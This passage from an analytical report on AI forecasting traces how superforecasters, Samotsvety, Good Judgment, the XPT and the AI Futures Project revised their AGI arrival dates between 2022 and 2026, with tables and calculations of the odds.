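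The teams broadly agreed that progress had been impressive but differed on how much weight to give it. In one team, a few forecasters extrapolated from the models of the previous year or two and put their median date for advanced AI less than ten years away. Their teammates looked instead at the roughly 75-year history of the idea of AI, in which many optimistic predictions had failed. Another team argued that progress along an S-shaped curve looks exponential until it starts to slow, so forecasters can't tell from a steep trend how soon the slowdown will come.

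Forecasters who took the 75-year view had little reason to react to any single release. To them ChatGPT could be one more impressive result in a field that had produced impressive results before. (On AI benchmarks, the superforecasters went on to underestimate progress even more than the experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.)

Those who favoured earlier dates also argued that larger versions of existing systems might be enough for AGI without new theory. They said that war could set off an AI arms race, that quantum computing might supply more processing power, and that researchers had often reached milestones sooner than expected. Some participants wanted to defer to people who had thought about the subject for longer, such as Ajeya Cotra, or to Metaculus, where one AGI date had come forward by 15 years within months.

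Others expected that AGI would need at least one further breakthrough, and that systems good at single tasks would generalise poorly. Hadshar records that they also doubted the inputs to progress could keep growing. They thought many problems would have no training data, because most human behaviour isn't digitised. One team cited an extrapolation in which spending reached $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the entire budgets of the largest companies. Recessions, regulation, a catastrophe, attacks on AI systems or war could also cause delay, though other participants had argued that war would speed progress. One team mentioned that humanity might live in a simulation whose operators would block AGI. Teams also pointed to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's failed predictions and suspected that Metaculus forecasts were too optimistic as well.

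Some reasons for late dates had more to do with the question than with AI. One team noted that probably no laboratory would aim for exactly those four abilities, and that the owner of a much better system might never test it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Another team's highest forecast was "never", because it put the chance of human extinction over such a long period above 5%. The superforecasters' 2060 forecast therefore partly reflects the chance that humans go extinct or that nobody is interested enough to run the tests.

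### The follow-up survey

In the follow-up survey, the institute asked for the probability of AGI by 2070. Its definition of AGI was almost the same as the one the FTX Foundation had given Samotsvety (cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation). The median estimate was 13% among superforecasters, 25% among all experts and 20% among AI experts.

The tournament had no question about 2070, but a straight line between the superforecasters' Bostrom answers for 2050 and 2100 gives an estimate:

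20.5% + (20 ÷ 50) × (74.8% − 20.5%) ≈ 42%

A different curve would change this number but not eliminate the gap. If the yearly chance of an affirmation were constant between 2050 and 2100, the figure for 2070 would be about 50%. The figure can't be below 20.5% on any curve, because an AGI that Bostrom has affirmed by 2050 also counts by 2070.

The drop from 42% to 13% cut the odds by a factor of 4.9, and the experts' drop from 61% to 25% cut theirs by a factor of 4.8. Over the same winter, Samotsvety's odds rose by a factor of 2.2. Some XPT participants may have answered before ChatGPT's release on 30 November, so the survey doesn't cleanly measure opinion after it. Even so, the change from one questionnaire to the other had a much larger effect than any the release had on these forecasters' views, and in the opposite direction.

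### Why the figure fell

Besides using different wording, the survey drew 78 superforecasters instead of about 30, offered no rewards and involved no teamwork.

The institute asked in both the tournament and the survey, in the same words, whether world economic output would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2100, so this question provides a rough control. The median probability was 2.75% among 34 superforecasters in the tournament and 3% among 78 in the survey. The answer hardly changed, even though the survey had more than twice as many superforecasters and no rewards or teams. If those differences could cut the odds of AGI to a fifth, they should have had some effect here too. The control is imperfect, because people who think explosive growth is nearly impossible may give a low number under any conditions.

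The result was different for the experts. Their median on the growth question fell from 16.9% to 10%. The AI experts' median fell from 25% to 5%, as the number of them answering rose from five to 23. The wording was identical, yet the AI experts' odds fell by a factor of six, about as much as their odds of AGI. A change in who answered could explain all of the change among AI experts.

A change in who responded is a weaker explanation for the superforecasters. Those who took part both times had given almost the same Bostrom forecasts as the full group, 21% by 2050 and 74.9% by 2100, so the dropouts made little difference. The institute had assigned questions at random, so the additional respondents should have been about as sceptical of AGI as the people assigned the Bostrom question, though some enthusiasts may also have chosen to answer it as an extra.

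The loss of rewards may also have mattered less than it seems. Hadshar describes the tournament's forecasts as incentivized, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that on the existential-risk questions participants first stated their own beliefs for no reward, and that the institute's report focuses on those answers. If the AGI questions worked the same way, the institute was comparing two sets of unrewarded answers. Survey respondents didn't discuss the questions with a team, but they had just spent four months in a tournament where everyone had to forecast the dangers of AI, so they had already been exposed to the arguments.

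The difference in wording is the most convincing explanation for the fall. Bostrom could affirm that AGI exists as soon as somebody demonstrates it in a laboratory, whereas the survey's definition requires AI cheap enough to replace workers, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters' forecasts for the Bostrom question pass 13% in about 2042, so wording could explain the whole fall only if they expected the economic milestone about 28 years after Bostrom's affirmation. Most AI researchers would probably find that too slow. But these superforecasters gave only a 3% chance to a year of explosive growth this century, so they evidently doubted that even very capable AI would transform the economy quickly. Some may also have thought that Bostrom would accept a system that never became a cheap substitute for labor.

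### Contradictory answers

The definitions may not explain the whole discrepancy, because participants contradicted themselves within the survey. The institute asked whether they agreed that "AGI will arise within the next 50 years", meaning by the end of 2072. Among the superforecasters, 38% agreed or strongly agreed, although their median probability for 2070 was 13%.

Those two figures could both be right, since a large minority can believe what the median person doubts. But some forecasters' own answers conflicted. Only 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a chance of 50% or more, so at least one in eight agreed that AGI will arise within 50 years while giving it less than an even chance by 2070. The two years after 2070 can't plausibly account for the difference. The experts were even less consistent, with 61% agreeing with the statement and 36% giving a probability of at least 50%.

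The forecasts of economic growth were also contradictory. The survey included the question about growth above 15% by 2100 and another about "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as the same growth. An event can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100, yet the superforecasters' medians were 3.75% for 2070 and 3% for 2100, the experts' were 16% and 10%, and the AI experts' were 15% and 5%. Some participants must therefore have been inconsistent. Calling the event "transformative AI" seems to have made it sound more likely.

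The institute also fed some of the tournament's forecasts into two models of AI progress. One was Cotra's biological anchors model. The other was Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which estimates when AI will match human performance on a task important enough to be transformative. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* sets that model's results beside the participants' direct answers. Putting everything together for 2070 gives a wide range:

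| Route to a forecast for 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, four criteria | over 50% | over 50% |
| Direct Approach model with their inputs | 53% | 65% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI (interpolated) | 42% | 61% |
| Biological anchors model with their inputs | about 35% | not given |
| AGI, economic definition | 13% | 25% |
| Transformative AI, growth above 15% | 3.75% | 16% |

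The model results aren't anyone's considered opinion, because the modellers supplied the remaining assumptions. The targets also differ, which justifies some of the range. But the superforecasters' odds in the Direct Approach row are 29 times those in the last row, though both are labelled "transformative AI". Hadshar notes that participants gave later dates when the institute asked directly about AGI or transformative AI than when it asked indirectly.

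### Samotsvety's answer to the same question

AGI forecasts can depend heavily on who is asked, even when the question is worded almost the same way. Samotsvety's forecast of September 2022 implies about a 52% chance of AGI by 2070, based on a straight line between its figures for 2042 and 2100. Those odds are seven times those of the XPT's superforecasters, even though Samotsvety answered before ChatGPT and most of the survey period came after it. Samotsvety's most sceptical member gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2042, close to the median superforecaster's figure for 2070.

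The two groups combined their answers differently, but that can't account for the gap. The XPT's 13% is a median, which doesn't depend on how high the highest answers are. Half the superforecasters answered 13% or below, and only 26% answered 50% or above, so their mean must be between 16% and 45%, which is still below Samotsvety's 52%.

Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain it either. About five of Samotsvety's forecasters had some expertise in AI, but the 23 AI experts in the XPT's survey gave AGI by 2070 only a 20% chance. Effective altruism doesn't fully explain it, since the same calculation gives about 50% for the five Samotsvety members who weren't deeply involved in the movement before joining. The long report on power-seeking AI that most of Samotsvety's forecasters had read may explain more, because people willing to work through it may already have taken early AGI more seriously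 than the average superforecaster did.

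## Good Judgment's superforecasters before and after GPT-4, September 2022 to May 2023

In September 2022, 21 of Good Judgment's superforecasters reviewed Joe Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, the same long report most of Samotsvety's forecasters had read, and put probabilities on each step of its argument. Another 12 superforecasters joined later, and the enlarged group gave its last forecasts in the spring of 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Over those months, the median probability that the report's AI milestone would arrive by 2070 rose from 67.5% to 80%. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out during the project, but the group's membership and the way it worked also changed over that time.

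### The review

FTX's Future Fund started the project. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that employed Carlsmith, took it over with a $231,000 contract that also covered separate forecasts of when AGI would arrive.

Carlsmith had estimated the risk of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. Only the opening premise concerns arrival dates. It holds that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems with all of these properties:

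- They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion.
- They make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what the systems would gain by acquiring and keeping power over people.

The last property, which Carlsmith called strategic awareness, was somewhat ambiguous. One reviewer gave two forecasts for every premise, one for each possible meaning of the term.

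The 21 reviewers first answered alone. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge each other's views, and the other 12 joined at that stage. It reopened the questions for a final round in the spring. Some sources date the resulting medians to April 2023 and others to May, both after GPT-4's release on 14 March. Each final figure is the median of everyone's most recent forecast, so it includes older forecasts from anyone who skipped the last round.

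| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Reviewers alone, September 2022 | Whole group, spring 2023 | Change in the group's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | × 1.9 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% | × 1.6 |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 50% | 58% | × 1.4 |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% | × 0.8 |
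| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | × 0.3 |
| That counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | × 0.2 |

The superforecasters ended up more confident than Carlsmith that such systems were coming, but they put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route at 1% by 2070, compared with 5% in his report.

### What could have raised the median

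The probability that the systems would be feasible by 2070 rose from 67.5% to 80%, which nearly doubled the odds, from 2.1:1 to 4:1. Samotsvety's odds of AGI by late 2042 had risen by a similar factor, 2.2, in less than five months. The superforecasters' increase isn't a fair measure of how strongly they took the winter's AI news, because the same 21 people did not answer alone both times. At least three other factors could explain the rise.

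Very few reviewers needed to change their minds for the median to move. Their first answers ranged from 5% to 91.5%, with seven reviewers at 35% or less, nine at 80% or more, and only five in between. The median fell among those five. If the reviewers at 67.5% and 70% had both moved to 80% and nobody else had changed their answer, the median would have been 80%. Knowledge of AI doesn't explain the split. The ten reviewers Good Judgment classed as AI experts had a higher median than the other eleven (75% against 60%), but both groups included people below 10% and people at 90% or above.

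The newcomers alone could also have raised the median to 80%. The median of 33 forecasts is the 17th, and nine of the original reviewers were already at 80% or higher, so eight such answers among the 12 newcomers would have been enough without any reviewer changing a forecast. That isn't the most likely explanation, because if the newcomers had been drawn at random from people like the original reviewers, the chance of eight or more giving at least 80% would be about 9%. But fewer high answers from the newcomers, combined with one or two reviewers raising their forecasts to at least 80%, would have had the same effect.

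Discussion on the platform is harder to quantify, though the other premises give some idea of how far the medians could move for reasons unrelated to AI news. The last premise is the most useful for this. Whether the permanent disempowerment of humanity would count as an existential catastrophe is largely a question of ethics, and neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 has much bearing on it. Yet the median fell from 76.5% to 40%, which cut the odds to about a fifth. Debate and new members must have caused most of that fall, and it is a much larger change than the one on feasibility. (The reviewers' answers to this premise were clumped too, with nine at 95% or more and seven at 20% or less, so its median was just as easy to shift.)

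ChatGPT and GPT-4 could still explain the change in the feasibility median. It moved in the direction one would expect if the forecasters were responding to them, and some of the 21 probably did revise upwards for that reason. Forecasts not updated since the autumn could even obscure part of the effect. A median from the end of the platform discussion would help to separate the effect of the new models from that of the debate, but Good Judgment released no figures between the isolated answers and the spring. The released figures give little more than an upper limit. Even if all of the change came from new models, the forecasters treated eight months that included ChatGPT and GPT-4 as evidence worth a factor of about two.

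### Forecasts of AGI itself

For the separate AGI questions, the forecasters used a definition like the Future Fund's, under which AGI is a computer program that can do any human's job for $25 an hour or less. In spring 2023, their median probabilities of AGI were 12% by the start of 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100.

These numbers have no published starting values. The table published with the reviews gives each person's September 2022 answers on Carlsmith's premises, but its AGI columns are blank except for the final medians. The project therefore shows how forecasts for Carlsmith's milestone changed, but gives AGI forecasts at only one point in time.

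A straight line between the forecasts for 2070 and 2100 reaches a 50% chance of AGI in about 2085. The forecasters also thought AGI was less likely in any given year before 2043 than after it. Their 12% works out at roughly 0.65% a year up to 2043, while the later figures imply about 1.4% a year for the rest of the century. People who thought GPT-4 had brought AGI close would have put more of the probability in the earlier years.

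In January 2023, before GPT-4, Samotsvety's forecasters gave about 51% for late 2042, which is more than seven times the odds implied by Good Judgment's 12%. Their January question was about a Turing test, but even their 32% from September 2022, under an economic definition close to Good Judgment's, implies odds 3.5 times as high. The Metaculus community's AGI dates were also moving earlier during these months. The gap is smaller for 2100, when Good Judgment gave 60% and Samotsvety 81%, so the two groups disagreed mostly about the next few decades.

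### Why 80% and 40%

The same project produced an 80% chance of one AI milestone by 2070 and a 40% chance of another, a sixfold difference in odds. The definitions justify much of the gap. Carlsmith's systems need to beat the best humans only at some set of powerful tasks, whereas AGI has to be able to do every job. Read literally, that requirement includes nursing and plumbing, and the last few occupations to be automated could delay the date by decades. AGI also has to exist, whereas Carlsmith's systems need only be possible and affordable to build, which could be true even if governments banned them or nobody chose to build them. And AGI's price of $25 an hour is a stricter test than affordability, since a company or an army might pay far more for a machine that could outthink its rivals.

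Any AI that could do every human job would presumably also satisfy Carlsmith's definition. The forecasters' two medians therefore imply that, if his systems are feasible by 2070, there is still only an even chance that AGI exists by then. Extending the line through the AGI figures for 2070 and 2100 puts the probability of AGI at 80% in 2130, 60 years after Carlsmith's milestone reaches that level. That is a long time for machines that already outdo the best scientists and strategists to remain unable to do some human jobs, especially if they can be put to work on the remaining problems.

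Some of the gap may therefore be the kind of inconsistency that XPT participants showed when answering differently worded questions about the same future. A sceptic who considers Carlsmith's premises one at a time can easily grant the first, feasibility, because there are five more to object to. If asked directly whether AGI will exist, the same sceptic can express doubt only in that one answer. This is a guess about psychology, but it fits the medians, which are above Carlsmith's for the early premises and far below his for the late ones.

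### The XPT's 13%

The 40% is also much higher than the 13% that the XPT's superforecasters gave for AGI by 2070 in the survey that ended in February 2023, a 4.5-fold difference in odds. Both figures are medians from superforecasters, and both definitions concern AI cheap enough to replace human workers. The XPT's definition also allowed for an equally profound transformation by other means, which should have made its figure higher.

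The change on Carlsmith's milestone suggests that most of this gap does not reflect a revision, even though GPT-4 came out between the survey and Good Judgment's final round. If Good Judgment's forecasters had raised their odds of AGI by the same factor of 1.9, they would have started in the autumn of 2022 at about 26%, still twice the XPT's figure. More than half of the gap (in log odds) would then have existed before ChatGPT, even on the generous assumption that new models caused the whole increase.

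As with Samotsvety, the remaining gap may be due more to having read Carlsmith's report than to expertise. If so, reading the report changed the superforecasters' forecasts for 2070 but did not bring their forecasts for 2043 into line with Samotsvety's.

### Skeptics and concerned experts, April and May 2023

In an eight-week debate that began on 1 April 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether reading and argument would change people's views on AI risk. Critics of the XPT had said that its superforecasters never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute matched 11 skeptics against 11 people concerned about AI. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the XPT, all of whom had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group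 consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, several of whom had strong forecasting records.

The skeptics put in a median of 80 hours and the concerned participants 31. Before the debate, the skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky arguing that this may be humanity's most important century, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Both had to summarize the opposing view during the call, and by the end of the project they could do this well.

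The participants also forecast when various kinds of powerful AI would arrive. These were the medians:

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI can reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030 | 70% | 65% |
| AI can assemble a complicated model car from written instructions by 2030 | 5% | 20% |
| World output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
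| AI surpasses human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force determining the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two sides practically agreed that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking this century. The skeptics were also at least as optimistic about AI's progress on some purely intellectual tasks. For example, they gave a 20% chance that by 2030 an AI would be responsible for solving a famous open math problem from a list that included the Millennium Prize problems, while the concerned side gave 10%.

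The skeptics and the concerned participants disagreed about how such an AI would affect the world. On economic growth, the highest forecast among the skeptics was 11.2%, and the lowest among the concerned participants was 15%. The skeptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks to keep requiring people, as had happened with self-driving cars. They thought physical skill would lag behind reasoning and that training data might run out. Two of them said in later interviews that they would revise their view of AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data much as humans do, since they expected limited gains from reading more text. Many skeptics also thought companies and governments might choose not to deploy powerful AI. Their median probability that it would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed was 20.4%, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

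The concerned participants replied that AI wouldn't need robots to act on the world, because it could work through computers or persuade and pay people. They also expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, which would shorten the long tail. Some thought that cleverly combining existing methods would be enough to reach human-level AI.

The skeptics' reasoning would also explain Good Judgment's 80% and 40%. A forecaster who expects brilliant machines within decades, but a long wait before they can do the last few jobs, should give a high number for Carlsmith's milestone and a much lower one for AGI. Still, the skeptics' 90% by 2100 is a poor proxy for superforecasters' AGI dates in general, because its threshold is 95% of cognitive domains instead of every job, and because the institute picked the skeptics for their views on extinction.

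The 405-year gap in the table's last row is less informative than it looks, because three of the 11 skeptics answered "never" and the question depends on much besides the power of AI. Two forecasters could expect equally capable machines in the same year and still give answers centuries apart. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), asked whether humans who defer to trustworthy AI advisers would count as displaced, and how to classify people who gradually turn themselves into artificial intelligences.

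### How far eight weeks of argument moved them

The debate doesn't show whether participants revised their arrival dates. The forecast of AI surpassing people by 2100 and the displacement dates come from a survey that the organisers added at a participant's suggestion, and Rosenberg and colleagues give one median per group for each. They highlight a before-and-after comparison for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned side's fell from 25% to 20%.

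The skeptics' median barely moved, but five of them raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. GPT-4 had some influence here. Three of those six said they had become less worried because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. One of the three cut a forecast from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination and a slowdown or halt in AI research now seemed more likely. Such a slowdown would delay powerful AI because of political decisions, not because AI was harder to build than expected.

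The growth question is an indirect check on whether the superforecasters had become more bullish. In the XPT's survey, their median chance of growth above 15% in some year by 2070 was 3.75%. The debate's skeptics, with GPT-4 available and after weeks of reading, gave 2%. They were a more skeptical group to begin with, so the comparison doesn't prove that superforecasters' views were unchanged, but it shows no sign of a large increase.

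The institute also asked what would change the participants' minds about catastrophe. Learning whether AI could write long, bug-free programs by 2030 would make no difference to the median skeptic. The most informative question on the list was whether the XPT's superforecasters would become much more worried, presumably because that would mean something persuasive had happened. These answers call for some caution. Members of the concerned group had mostly expected new AI policies to have little effect on their forecasts, but three of them revised their forecasts within two months because of policymakers' attention to AI.

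## Specialist teams and reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute did not begin surveying its LEAP panel until the following summer, and Samotsvety published no new AGI date in between. The best-documented revisions of the period come from two small teams that specialize in AI, the AI Futures Project and FutureSearch, and above all from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who have published new dates every few months since early 2025.

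These are individuals' forecasts, so changes in a group's membership can't shift them. But Lifland and Kokotajlo are colleagues who read the same evidence and argue about it with each other, so their forecasts provide much less evidence than two independent opinions would. Lifland's dates moved earlier during 2024, while Kokotajlo's stayed the same. In 2025 both men moved their dates later, and in 2026 both moved them earlier.

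### The milestones

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones on the way to AGI:

- **Superhuman coder.** An AI that does the programming side of AI research far faster than a company's best engineer, and cheaply enough to run many copies. The forecasts of April 2025 used this milestone.
- **Automated coder.** A company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The team adopted this milestone in December 2025 and considers it a little easier to reach than a superhuman coder.
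- **Superhuman AI researcher.** A company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- **AGI.** The team uses the term "top-expert-dominating AI" for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It needs no robots.

Comparing forecasts for different milestones can exaggerate a revision. In April 2025 Lifland expected a superhuman coder in 2030 and AGI in 2031. In January 2026 he expected an automated coder in early 2032 and AGI in January 2035. His AGI date moved back by about three and a half years, but comparing his first coding date with his last AGI date would give a delay of about four and a half.

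The milestones vary more in the team's older records. Kokotajlo's November 2023 date was for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, and one from 2020 was for a "point of no return", which may not coincide with AGI.

### How the length of a task becomes a date

Most of these forecasts start from measurements by the evaluator METR, which times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. METR then works out an AI's time horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. A stricter version requires 80% success and gives a much shorter time horizon.

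Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can start from the present horizon, choose a doubling time, and decide what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. The forecaster then multiplies the number of doublings needed to reach that horizon by the doubling time to estimate how long it will take.

The last of those choices is the hardest to defend. The AI Futures Project concedes that it's unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. Forecasters also disagree about whether the trend is superexponential, meaning each doubling takes less time than the one before, and that assumption can change the forecast date enormously.

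One of the two models behind the April 2025 forecasts extended the time-horizon trend in this way. The other, called "benchmarks and gaps", estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, and then added time for each difference between those problems and real work. The model that replaced them in December 2025 links task length to effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better software. It can therefore represent a slowdown in chip purchases or AI speeding up AI research, which a straight extrapolation can't.

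None of these models produces the final forecast by itself. The forecasters also weigh arguments intuitively, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains. In January 2026, for example, Lifland expected an automated coder a year and a half later than the model did. But he expected AGI a year and a half earlier, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

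### The forecasts behind *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists both men's median years for AGI back to 2018, with reasons where they remember them. These are the later ones, with figures for April 2026 calculated from the team's statement that its AGI medians had moved about a year and a half earlier:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
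|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In December 2022, Kokotajlo had settled on 2027. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that when they began drafting a scenario in early 2024, Kokotajlo thought AI already seemed very good at most things except "long-horizon agency", the ability to keep making progress on a task with many steps. Kokotajlo therefore thought training for that was the main thing missing.

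His median stayed at 2027 after GPT-4, o1 and the announcement of o3, though his opinion may still have changed. Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI, a median of mid-2027 implied a chance of about 14% a year in December 2022 and about 24% a year in January 2025.

Lifland moved his date from 2050 in July 2022 to 2032 in December 2024. He forgets exactly why he moved to 2038, but thinks it was probably partly because progress, including GPT-4, was faster than he had expected. He also forgets why he moved to 2035 in mid-2024, except that he had been spending a lot of time around people with earlier dates. He says he moved to 2032 because early versions of the team's model gave earlier dates than he expected and AI systems had scored higher on RE-Bench than he would have guessed. Neither man names o1 or o3 as a reason for any revision, although the RE-Bench scores may partly reflect the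 same progress.

In February 2025, two months after OpenAI announced o3, Kokotajlo moved his AGI date a year later, to 2028. He said the benchmarks-and-gaps argument had convinced him, but suspected he was persuaded by it because of events such as the "pretraining slowdown", a run of disappointing gains from training larger models on more text.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published that April, presents the resulting scenario, in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows about a year later. By then 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely, but no longer his median. A forecast with a long tail of late dates usually has a mode earlier than its median. The team kept the scenario's date because they thought changing it would be too much work. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's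 co-authors, says that other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, so readers might take the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

FutureSearch, which contributed to the forecasts published alongside the scenario, said six months later that it had predicted superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Lifland's models gave 2027 and 2028, so tripling the wait would put superhuman coders in the early to mid-2030s. FutureSearch's date for AGI would presumably have been later still.

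### Later dates after GPT-5

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 later that month. He credited a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and recommended Greenblatt's analysis. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought there were reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, and that AI might have reached a time horizon of eight hours by that summer. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours.

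These forecasts moved later even though progress had sped up. By Greenblatt's figures, the time horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run. The forecasts moved later because there had been no very large jump, even though AI companies had greatly expanded the kind of training that produced reasoning models and several had trained systems much bigger than GPT-4. A forecaster who had expected the 210-day trend to continue should have moved to an earlier date on the same data.

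In November Kokotajlo said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario and gave "around 2030" as his date. His revisions that year were mostly reactions to the pace of progress.

Lifland's revisions owed more to modelling. He moved from 2031 to 2033 in July, partly because he had corrected the team's earlier models and partly because of "downlift", METR's finding that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. In November he moved to 2035 because of intermediate results from a new model, which the team released in December. The new model also lengthened the gap he expected between the coding milestone and AGI. In April he had simply added one year to his date for a superhuman coder, but by January he expected AGI about three years after an automated coder. The longer gap accounted for roughly half of the delay in his AGI date, and a later date for the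 coding milestone accounted for the rest.

From April 2025 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median AGI date moved later by two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half. If each of them gave AGI a constant yearly chance, the passing of time accounts for only nine months of each shift. On the same assumption, Kokotajlo's odds of AGI by the end of 2030 fell by a factor of about 2.4 and Lifland's by a factor of about 1.9. Samotsvety had made a revision of similar size in the opposite direction in the winter of ChatGPT's release, when its odds of AGI by late 2042 rose by a factor of 2.2.

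Several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, made the change look bigger than it was. They compared the old modal year, 2027, with output from the new model, and presented that output as Kokotajlo's even though the model's website showed Lifland's settings by default. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

### Earlier dates in the spring of 2026

The team moved its forecasts earlier again within three months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

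Kokotajlo and Lifland mainly changed their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon. Both had put it at 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now put it at 4 and Lifland at 4.5. Kokotajlo also now thought an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person one year, rather than three, with 80% reliability. He lowered this requirement because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that winter.

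A simplified calculation shows how much each of these changes matters. Suppose that at the start of 2026 the best AI could do one-hour tasks with 80% reliability (a round number chosen for illustration), and count a working year as 2,000 hours. Three-year tasks are then 6,000 hours long, and reaching them takes

log₂(6,000 ÷ 1) ≈ 12.6 doublings.

At 5.5 months per doubling the wait is 69 months, and at 4 months it is 50. One-year tasks need about 11 doublings. The four combinations give these dates for an automated coder:

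| | Three-year tasks required | One-year tasks required |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 5.5 months | October 2031 | January 2031 |
| Doubling every 4 months | March 2030 | August 2029 |

The faster growth alone brings the date forward by 19 months because it shortens each of a dozen doublings by a month and a half. Cutting the requirement to a third saves only nine months by itself because it removes fewer than two doublings. Kokotajlo's actual date moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both dates are earlier than those in the table, which are October 2031 under his old assumptions and August 2029 under his new ones. In the full model, the later doublings come faster as AI begins to speed up research, which leaves less waiting time for a changed assumption to shorten.

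The team kept the structure of its model and changed the inputs, so the revision was mostly data-driven, though not all of the inputs were news about AI. The doubling time fell partly because Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend of the previous two years, partly because METR had issued a new version of its test with a steeper trend, and partly because the forecasters had re-examined old data. The requirement of one-year tasks is a judgment about what an impressive model implies. The team also cited the annualized revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which had passed $2.5 billion nine months after release, and gave a little weight to repeated claims by researchers at AI companies that automated AI research was close.

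Greenblatt also moved his forecast earlier, but such revisions are hard to trace to data. A reader questioned the change under the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, calculating that the latest trend brought month-long tasks only about six months closer than Greenblatt had estimated after GPT-5, while his median for fully automated AI research had moved two years earlier. Greenblatt answered that he now expected faster progress, more acceleration from AI itself, and an earlier start to superexponential growth. The last two are assumptions about the shape of the curve beyond the existing data. He had first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, but after closer thought he corrected himself, moved his forecast somewhat later, and remarked that his views weren't very stable on reflection.

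Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates differ for a similar reason. In one explanation, a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project blog, the team said that the two use different values for some parameters, but that the biggest remaining difference is probably "vibes". Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents is leading to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels that it is slower.

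### FutureSearch's tracker and Peter Wildeford

In April 2026 FutureSearch checked whether other forecasters had revised their dates in the same way. Its tracker covers fifteen people and organisations that have each made at least two precise forecasts and given some indication of their uncertainty. It tracks when they expect AI to be able to do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people.

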